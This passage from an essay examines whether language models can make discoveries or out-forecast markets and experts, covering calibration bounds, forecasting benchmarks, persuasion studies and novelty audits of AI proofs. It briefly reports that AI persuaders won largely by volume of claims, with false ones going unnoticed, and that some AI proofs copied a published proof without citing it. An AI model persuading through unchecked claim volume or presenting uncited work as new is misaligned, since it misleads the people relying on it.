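In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate to show that a calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods. Calibrated means, roughly, that the probability the model gives to a group of statements matches how often they really occur. If μ is 5 per cent, a calibrated model devotes about 5 per cent of its output to statements it hasn't seen. If it can't tell which of these are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, almost all of them will be false. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false statements, H, satisfies:

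H ≥ μ − C − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

C is the model's calibration error, and m grows with the ratio of false statements to true ones. With a million documents, a δ of 5 per cent and a large m, the last two terms come to about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model with a μ of 5 per cent would then state falsehoods at least 4.5 per cent of the time. (The bound is about what a model produces unprompted, so a chatbot that declines to answer can do better.)

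These assumptions also make discovery practically impossible, because every unseen statement is equally unlikely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of plausible conjectures. Given the training data, each conjecture on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β. It follows that:

α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries / false conjectures ≤ β/(1 − β)

If α is 10 per cent and β is 25 per cent, the model makes between three and nine false conjectures for every discovery. The expected share of its output that consists of discoveries, D, also has limits. Leaving out the terms for calibration error and sample size, these are:

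α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

Here ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If μ is 5 per cent and ρ is 60 per cent, then between 2 and 12.5 of every 1,000 statements will be discoveries. More monofacts raise both limits, because they suggest that the data don't cover the whole subject.

To test this, the researchers trained two small open models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to name materials from their chemical elements, desired properties and a partial description of their structure. The test materials entered a public database after the training data ended. In a second task, the models proposed a single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three types of cell. The researchers varied the share of one-off examples from 0 to 100 per cent while keeping the amount of training data the same. A larger share of one-off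 examples led to more correct answers in both tasks. The pattern remained when every training set contained the same 5,000 combinations of elements, so it wasn't just due to variety. On new materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, false answers increased along with correct ones.

The relationship disappeared when the models went through the reasoning examples three or five times, which made them less well calibrated. Training on DNA alone didn't help with materials. The researchers counted an answer as a discovery only if it matched one that people had already recorded, which excludes good answers that nobody has thought of.

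The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the training data contains no falsehoods, and the researchers admit that α and β are hard to estimate. More importantly for new concepts, it takes the space of statements and the frontier as given. It describes Boden's exploratory creativity well, but does little to explain how an idea that looks absurd, as the quantum would have in 1899, could become a plausible conjecture.

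A correct guess and a hallucination can look alike. If two conjectures each have a 20 per cent chance of being true given everything the model has read, the model has no basis for preferring one, even if only one is true. People face the same difficulty. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained a drift in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, turned out not to exist. Astronomers needed observations to tell which proposal was right.

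### A theory of gravity without a checker

On November 25, 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who is also affiliated with Stanford, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He had worked on it for months with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. Physicists have tried for almost a century to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, but they can't remove the infinities that the usual calculations give.

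Chandrasekaran considers the region between an earlier event and a later one, bounded by the paths light can take. He solves the classical equations of gravity on that boundary before converting them to quantum form. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), he gets a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the quanta of gravity, where the standard expansion gives infinity. He also recovers the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, a quarter of its surface area in natural units.

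Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that nobody can check Chandrasekaran's theory in Lean and have an answer the next day. Even a perfect formal check wouldn't show that the theory describes our universe, because a consistent theory can describe a different one. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) contrasts this with general relativity, which gained acceptance by predicting how far starlight bends near the sun before astronomers measured it in 1919. Chandrasekaran's theory covers only empty space and has so far made no measurable predictions.

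Chandrasekaran's correction to the entropy formula agrees with one that the physicist Ashoke Sen had derived by another method, according to РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6*. The agreement makes a gross error in that calculation less likely, but Sen's result was already public, so Chandrasekaran and the model could have known what answer to aim for.

Other physicists disagree about what Chandrasekaran has achieved. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thinks the preprint solves none of the serious problems. Oppenheim, who defends a rival theory, used Claude to help find about a dozen faults. Peter Woit of Columbia dismissed the work as worthless publicity for OpenAI. Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed, because the preprint contains work that would once have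 taken years. A more specific objection is that Chandrasekaran assumes a basic symmetry of general relativity as an axiom, without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms.

Physicists can judge a narrower result much faster. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. An internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). They had an established equation that the formula had to satisfy. Peer review is a weaker safeguard. The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* recounts how *Physics Letters B* published an article based on GPT-5's work that Oppenheim later concluded was wrong.

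Even if Chandrasekaran's theory is right, it may not show that a model can form a new concept. In October, he used a different project to describe how he divides his work with AI agents. He said the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions, while the agents calculate, explore alternatives and review the arguments (Exame, *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica*, 2026). If he worked the same way on this theory, the model only deduced the consequences of a new idea that he supplied.

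## What needs new observations, and how well models predict the unknown

Reading cannot settle whether Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity is true, because the existing evidence, like Brahe's records of Mars, fits more than one theory. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

### Three ways to copy DNA

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out that DNA consists of two strands wound round each other, each of which determines the other. Biologists then had three serious ideas about how a cell copies it:

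- **Separate strands:** the strands come apart, and the cell builds a new partner for each.
- **Whole copy:** the original molecule stays intact, and the cell makes an entirely new one.
- **Patchwork:** the cell breaks up the original and spreads the pieces through both copies.

All three fitted the published evidence. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl reported an experiment that told them apart. They grew bacteria on food containing a heavy form of nitrogen until all the DNA was heavy, then moved them to ordinary food. By spinning the DNA in a centrifuge, they could see how heavy it was after each round of cell division. The three ideas predict different results:

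| Idea | After one division | After two divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate strands | All half-heavy | Half half-heavy, half light |
| Whole copy | Half heavy, half light | A quarter heavy, the rest light |
| Patchwork | All half-heavy | All a quarter heavy |

The bacteria matched the top row. A language model trained on the biology of 1957 could have worked out this table by deduction alone. It might also have guessed the right row, since Watson and Crick had already suggested it, but nothing in its training text could have shown that the guess was right.

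### Choosing the most informative experiment

A model that can't make an observation can still help people choose which one to make. The usual measure is expected information gain, where W is the fact in question:

gain = H(W) − E[H(W | result)]

This is mutual information again, with the experiment's result as the data: the average amount of uncertainty that the result removes.

Suppose a biologist in 1957 considers the three ideas equally likely. Her uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If she measures after one division, she has a one-in-three chance of seeing separate heavy and light DNA, which would leave only one idea. Otherwise she will see only half-heavy DNA, which leaves two ideas and 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, 0.667 bits remain, so she gains 0.918 bits. Measuring after two divisions gains the full 1.585 bits, because each idea predicts a different result. Measuring before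 any division gains nothing. Bacteria divide quickly, so the second division is well worth waiting for.

Choosing tests well matters more when there are more possibilities. If a fault has 1,000 equally likely causes and each test can rule out only one, finding the cause takes about 500 tests on average, but ten are enough if each test can rule out half of the remaining causes. A model that knows the literature thoroughly might find such tests where people wouldn't, which would reduce the number of observations needed but not eliminate the need for them.

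The calculation needs a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. If the true explanation isn't on the list, an experiment with a high expected gain may only help the biologist choose among wrong answers.

### Language models that direct laboratory work

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the machinery of broken-up cells. The mixture's many ingredients interact, so nobody can calculate the best recipe. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes, and the cost per gram of the test protein fell to 40 per cent below the best published figure.

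People chose the goal, built the system, prepared the materials and loaded the machines. The companies demonstrated the result on one protein, and an ordinary optimisation program might also have found a cheaper recipe with 36,000 tests. But the recipe's performance was a new fact that nobody could have found by reading.

Other projects leave more of the work to people. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a system of language-model agents. Robin proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with ripasudil, an existing eye drug. It suggested the experiments and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work. The tests were on cells in a dish, so they couldn't show whether the drug helps patients.

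The pace of this work depends more on equipment, time and money than on the model's speed. If a round of experiments takes a week, a laboratory can complete only 52 rounds in a year, even if the model designs each one in a minute. More robots would let the laboratory test more recipes per round, but the model would still need each round's results before designing the next. The laboratory may also be unable to afford the experiment that the model identifies as most informative.

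### BrainBench

To choose experiments well, a model needs good probabilities for their results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) compares models with human experts on BrainBench, a test built from abstracts in recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item has two versions of an abstract with the same background and method, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. The experts chose the version they thought was real. A model's choice was the version whose words it predicted better, meaning the one with the lower average −log P penalty.

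The models chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time and the experts about 63 per cent. Further training on neuroscience papers improved the models. Like the experts, they were more often right when they were more confident.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on scientific text written backwards, and these models also did very well on BrainBench. This suggests that a model can succeed by picking up statistical patterns in papers, without following an argument from method to result as a reader would. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of understanding, though a model could make useful predictions either way.

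BrainBench is also easier than real research, because someone has already designed the experiment and narrowed the result to two options. Choosing between two equally likely options takes 1 bit of information. If a predictor is right 81 per cent of the time, with the same confidence on every item, about 0.7 bits must still come from the experiment.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts of public events are a harder test, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its prediction. The standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

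Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 95 per cent scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't. One who says 55 per cent scores 0.2025 or 0.3025 respectively. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low score doesn't show that a forecaster knew much about individual questions. If one event in ten happens, someone who says 10 per cent every time scores 0.09 without reading the questions.

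A prediction market gives a much stronger comparison. People trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36 per cent. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading until the price moves. The price therefore pools public information with some private information, much as Hayek described. A model that reliably forecasts better than the market price has either made better use of the same information or had information the traders lacked. Mantic, a British forecasting company, gives its AI data from behind paywalls, so if the AI beats the market, its advantage may come from that data rather than from public information.

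### Whether a forecast adds anything to the price

A model can be less accurate than the market and still add information if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the market's probabilities are typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the model's by 14, and the errors are independent. A blend that gives the model a third of the weight is typically wrong by about 8 points. If the model mostly copies the price, it repeats the market's errors, and the blend is no better than the market alone.

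Researchers can test this by fitting past outcomes to a combination of the two:

o ≈ a + b × price + c × forecast

If c is reliably above zero, the forecast adds something once the price is known.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts were less accurate than the market prices on a set of heavily traded prediction markets. But the best combination of the two, which gave the system's forecasts about a third of the weight, was more accurate than the prices alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studies markets on what words people will say in public, also found that combining a model's forecast with the market price improved accuracy.

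*ForecastGym* (2026), published a year after the AIA result, found no such gain. These are the Brier scores at the last point it tested on each question:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of four models | 0.219 |
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Half model, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth model, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The blend did better as the market's weight increased. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the company Vaticinus, makes a similar claim about leading models over two years, but finds that human superforecasters add much more. This preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its evidence on human forecasters comes from one round of questions.

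Some of the disagreement probably comes from timing and access to news. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), some models beat the market when the event was far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached, because traders reacted faster to news. Reacting more slowly to news doesn't explain the whole gap. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models that had no recent news with the market price on the day each model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

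### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the longest-running comparison between AI and superforecasters. It uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Half the questions come from statistics such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

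Progress has been a little faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best system, built by the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

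Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that all the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024. Current AI systems have answered different questions, so comparing them with the human forecasters depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

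Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench also doesn't show that a system has added any information to the market price, because the benchmark gives forecasters that price with the question. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated what ForecastBench's own baseline models would have scored by copying the price. On an index where higher is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying it would have scored 70.9.

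Of the 527 forecasters that answered enough questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market on a test without that correction. Dominus thinks that test is fair for those two because others had singled them out beforehand.

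The market has an advantage in this analysis because it is scored on its price on the day forecasts were due, while forecasters saw a price ten days older. Some of the 442 may therefore have lost because the market's price reflected newer information. This advantage also makes Cassi AI's lead more impressive, unless its system looked up the newer price.

### Live tournaments

Tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts because people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period. The forecasting site Metaculus has run several that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each tournament. Zero means equal performance:

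| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be significant. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

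On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

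The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. It also gives the most points to those who are closest to the truth for longest, which helps a program that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results. He says the advantage comes from reading public sources that few forecasters would have had time to read. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Preseen's agents do in half an hour what would take him a week.

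Betting tests a model's forecasts directly against market prices. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth, lets its AI bet on Kalshi when its forecasts differ from the market price, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6 per cent between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, but with so many traders, a few will make very large profits by luck.

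Most of this evidence concerns whether something will happen in the next few months, but policymakers often want to know what would happen if they did something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, and that in November 2026 experts still thought they were worse than top superforecasters. These questions are hard for people too, because a record of what happened often doesn't show what caused it.

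### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the error in these forecasts can't be removed because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes both predictions.

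The Brier score makes the idea of irreducible error precise. If an event has probability q and a forecaster says p, her expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can reduce the first part to zero by saying exactly q, but she can't reduce the rest. If q is 30 per cent, the best expected score she can get is 0.21.

However, q depends on what the forecaster can know, so an error that is irreducible for one forecaster may be reducible for another with more information or better methods. A coin toss is 50–50 to most people, but someone with a high-speed camera and some physics could predict many tosses. An election may look even to someone who reads the polls, but less even to someone who has talked to the voters pollsters miss.

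So far, the forecasting half of the prediction has held up. The best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best people, and nobody has shown that they are clearly ahead. The last two Metaculus tournaments look as if the bots caught up and then stopped, as one would expect if both are near a limit. But bots that were going to overtake people would also draw level with them at some point. If the bots stay level for several more tournaments while models keep improving at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much stronger.

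A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Even if the two were equally accurate, an organisation could use FutureSearch to get good forecasts on thousands of questions that it would never have paid people to answer.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. One example is a number between 0 and 1 that is doubled every day, with any whole-number part dropped. In binary, the number loses its first digit after the point each day. Someone who has measured the starting number to 30 binary digits, or about one part in a billion, knows one fewer digit each day, and after 30 days she knows nothing about where the number is between 0 and 1. To predict it for 60 days, she would have to measure the starting number a billion times more precisely. Being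 more intelligent wouldn't help her, because she already knows the rule perfectly.

The atmosphere behaves similarly. According to Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become no better than random about 15 days ahead. Better instruments help less than in the example, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. A superintelligent forecaster with today's measurements would face the same difficulty. It could still predict that July will be warmer than January in London, because chaos makes the details of the weather harder to predict than its averages.

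Nobody knows how much of politics or economics is like this. Forecasters can reach a limit because of chaos, missing information or bad reasoning, and only chaos would stop every possible predictor. Superforecasters show that bad reasoning matters a good deal. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

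### Persuasion

Persuasion is where the claim that people are near the limit looks weakest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows how far agreement moved compared with a chat about something unrelated:

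| Persuader | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14, depending on the experiment |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no individual human score exceeded the AI's average.

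The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing the false ones.

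This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that, although machines are faster than people, speed is irrelevant in most areas. Speed seems to have been decisive in these conversations. The result is weak evidence that AI knows more than people do, since a debater with unlimited time could have looked up the same facts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction was narrower, and this study doesn't refute it, because nobody in the study had to do anything that would seriously harm their own interests. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. But people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test with a £20 bonus.

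The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

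## How to test whether a result goes beyond the public record

Discoveries are harder to test than forecasts, which researchers can compare with market prices. A model that seems to make a discovery may have read the answer in training, found it with a search tool or got it from the person asking. Researchers have tried several ways to rule out these explanations.

### Models that know nothing after a date

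Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Such a model couldn't have memorised the theory.

Einstein thought of the falling man in 1907 and published the equivalence principle soon afterwards, so the principle could be in the training text of a model with a 1911 cutoff, as in Hassabis's test. That test would therefore show whether a model can get from the principle to the finished equations. Researchers would have to end the training text in about 1906 to test the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't make.

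In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far they have reported results on easier tasks.

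One test used the pretraining penalty, −log P, to measure how unlikely the model rated each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The penalty rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. It is only a rough measure of how well the model can predict events, because a sentence about the 1950s may contain a word such as "transistor", which nobody had coined in 1930. The word raises the penalty even if the model could have predicted the event.

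In the other task, they gave vintage models a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than similar models trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. The best answer came from a prompt that included a function for encoding a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a model with 100 attempts could also find a one-character change by trial and error.

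Later information also got into the training text. An earlier talkie model with 7 billion weights clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, his programme of the 1930s, and the 13-billion-weight model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions to old books. The researchers built a filter to remove anachronisms, but it missed some.

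A leak about the United Nations is easy to recognise, because nobody in 1930 could have worked out that it would exist. A leaked sentence about computing machines would be much more troublesome, because the model might repeat the idea and appear to have invented it. Outsiders would need to search the training text to check for this, but in spring 2026 talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered three models and no dataset. Willison (2026) points out in the blog post *Introducing talkie* that Claude models helped to train the chat version, which is another source of modern influence. The version without chat training is therefore the better one to test.

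A vintage model may fail simply because it is weak. Software that reads scanned pages makes many errors, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on its raw output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. They also trained a "modern twin" of the vintage model talkie on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computing. If talkie can't derive Einstein's equations and the twin can't either, despite having read about them, talkie's failure is weak evidence that models can't make discoveries.

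### Questions with unpublished answers

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test current models. The ideal question is one that came up in a mathematician's own research, and that the mathematician has solved but not yet put online. In February 2026, the group of 11 mathematicians published ten such questions, posted their own proofs in encrypted form, and let anyone try the questions for about a week.

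The organisers couldn't interpret many of the first-round results. According to Harvard University, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much of the work mathematicians had done. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, gave each 24 hours and allowed no human help. Thirty specialists then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one system gave an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems.

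One of these problems concerned an equation for heat flow with random disturbances. Its three authors had taken four to five weeks to solve it and credited having the right mix of specialists. One AI system solved it within the 24 hours with a different proof, which impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work.

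By the third round, in October, every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness (a program that calls one or more models and organises their work), solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

A success in First Proof goes beyond what the public record states, but not beyond what people know, because somebody already has a proof. This means the organisers know that each problem is solvable and roughly how long it took a person. The results don't show what share of all research questions AI can solve, because the organisers chose questions with short proofs, which favours the systems, and looked for ones that standard methods wouldn't answer, which makes the test harder. The test also leaves out choosing what to ask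 and building new theories, which the organisers consider at least as important.

An unpublished answer can leak through a chatbot. When the organisers tried out questions for the first round, they switched off the option to share their conversations for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second round, they used a service that kept no data.

### Open problems

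If a model is tested on a problem that nobody has solved, then as far as anyone knows, not even a private answer exists. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom chose from the 652 unsolved problems on his website. He looked for those whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Bloom can overlook a published solution, as the episode of October 2025 showed, but he is less likely to have done so here because mathematicians have studied most of these problems for decades.

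Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures in Lean, and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Luck is a poor explanation of Astra's two successes, because when Epoch AI ran those two problems again, Astra solved one six times out of six and the other four out of four. Without those reruns, two successes against another model's none would be a small difference. If two successes fell at random among the two models' attempts, 68 each, both would be Astra's about a quarter of the time.

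Astra solved three more problems with larger budgets and repeated attempts, although all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. One of these was Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős believed that for n numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction people had found got the fraction down to about 0.22. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

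No model could have copied that answer, but a new answer may not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. After only a brief look at how the proofs differ, they think Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture use three distinct arguments. That would be surprising if the model were repeating one memorised argument.

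Failure on this test is hard to interpret because a model must also write its argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of that length came from proving a known theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could therefore find a valid argument and still fail because the money ran out during the translation.

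The test also becomes less useful as conjectures are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them by OpenAI's release that month. Later models may learn those proofs in training. Epoch AI can then compare models on the unsolved ones, but there will be fewer of them, and they will probably be the hardest.

### Disguised discoveries

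Researchers can also use old discoveries if they hide what the discoveries are. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind with an OpenAI model of 20 billion weights. The model had to say which of two theories reinterprets what people already knew. For example, Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions as Hendrik Lorentz's theory but has no need for Lorentz's ether, a substance that was supposed to fill space. The researchers first used the real names and then replaced them all with meaningless ones. These are the shares of correct choices, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

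| Episode | Real names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or the ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were remembering the history rather than judging the theories. They think it still recognised relativity in disguise because the formula contains (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is identifiable whatever the symbols are called.

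The invented episodes weaken this conclusion. The model can't have read their history, yet its score fell by more on them than on any of the real ones. Replacing the names may therefore have removed information the model needed to reason, as well as clues to the source. Researchers could check this by giving the disguised version to physicists. If the physicists also did no better than chance, the disguise would have made the question unanswerable.

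The experiment also used only five questions, each asked 12 times, for a total of 60 trials. The researchers don't claim that the result holds for other episodes. And picking the better of two theories is much easier than thinking of one, so even a high score on a well-disguised test wouldn't show that a model could have made the discovery.

### Searching for the nearest earlier source

In a novelty audit, the auditors search the literature for the closest thing to a finished result. They have to search for the idea as well as the wording, since another field may have used different terms. They should also read what the system downloaded and what its user told it.

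First Proof's organisers dropped two candidate questions before the second round after models connected them to published work. A model immediately reduced one question to a published result. For the other, a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

Auditing the solutions also showed that some relied closely on published work. The geometer Richard Schwartz contributed a problem related to his proof about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. He changed the setting so that a system couldn't simply quote his theorem. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Several solutions followed his phrasing line by line and kept his labels for points, without citing him. The organisers say they would have treated this as plagiarism in a person's work.

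Schwartz had also estimated the problem's difficulty beforehand. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years. This suggests that a practical measure of novelty is how long a competent person would need with the nearest earlier source in front of her. By that measure the three solutions added little, although they had adapted a difficult proof correctly.

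Auditors can't rely on a system to cite its sources. In the October round, the referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

An audit can show that a result is old by finding an earlier source, but auditors can miss sources, so passing an audit doesn't prove that a result is new. Suppose that half of 100 supposedly new results have an earlier source, and that auditors find 80 per cent of those sources. They will reject 40 results and pass 60, including ten old ones, so a result that passes still has a one-in-six chance of being old. The organisers can estimate how much the auditors miss by including some results whose earlier sources they know but the auditors don't.

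### Unfamiliar games and abstract sequences

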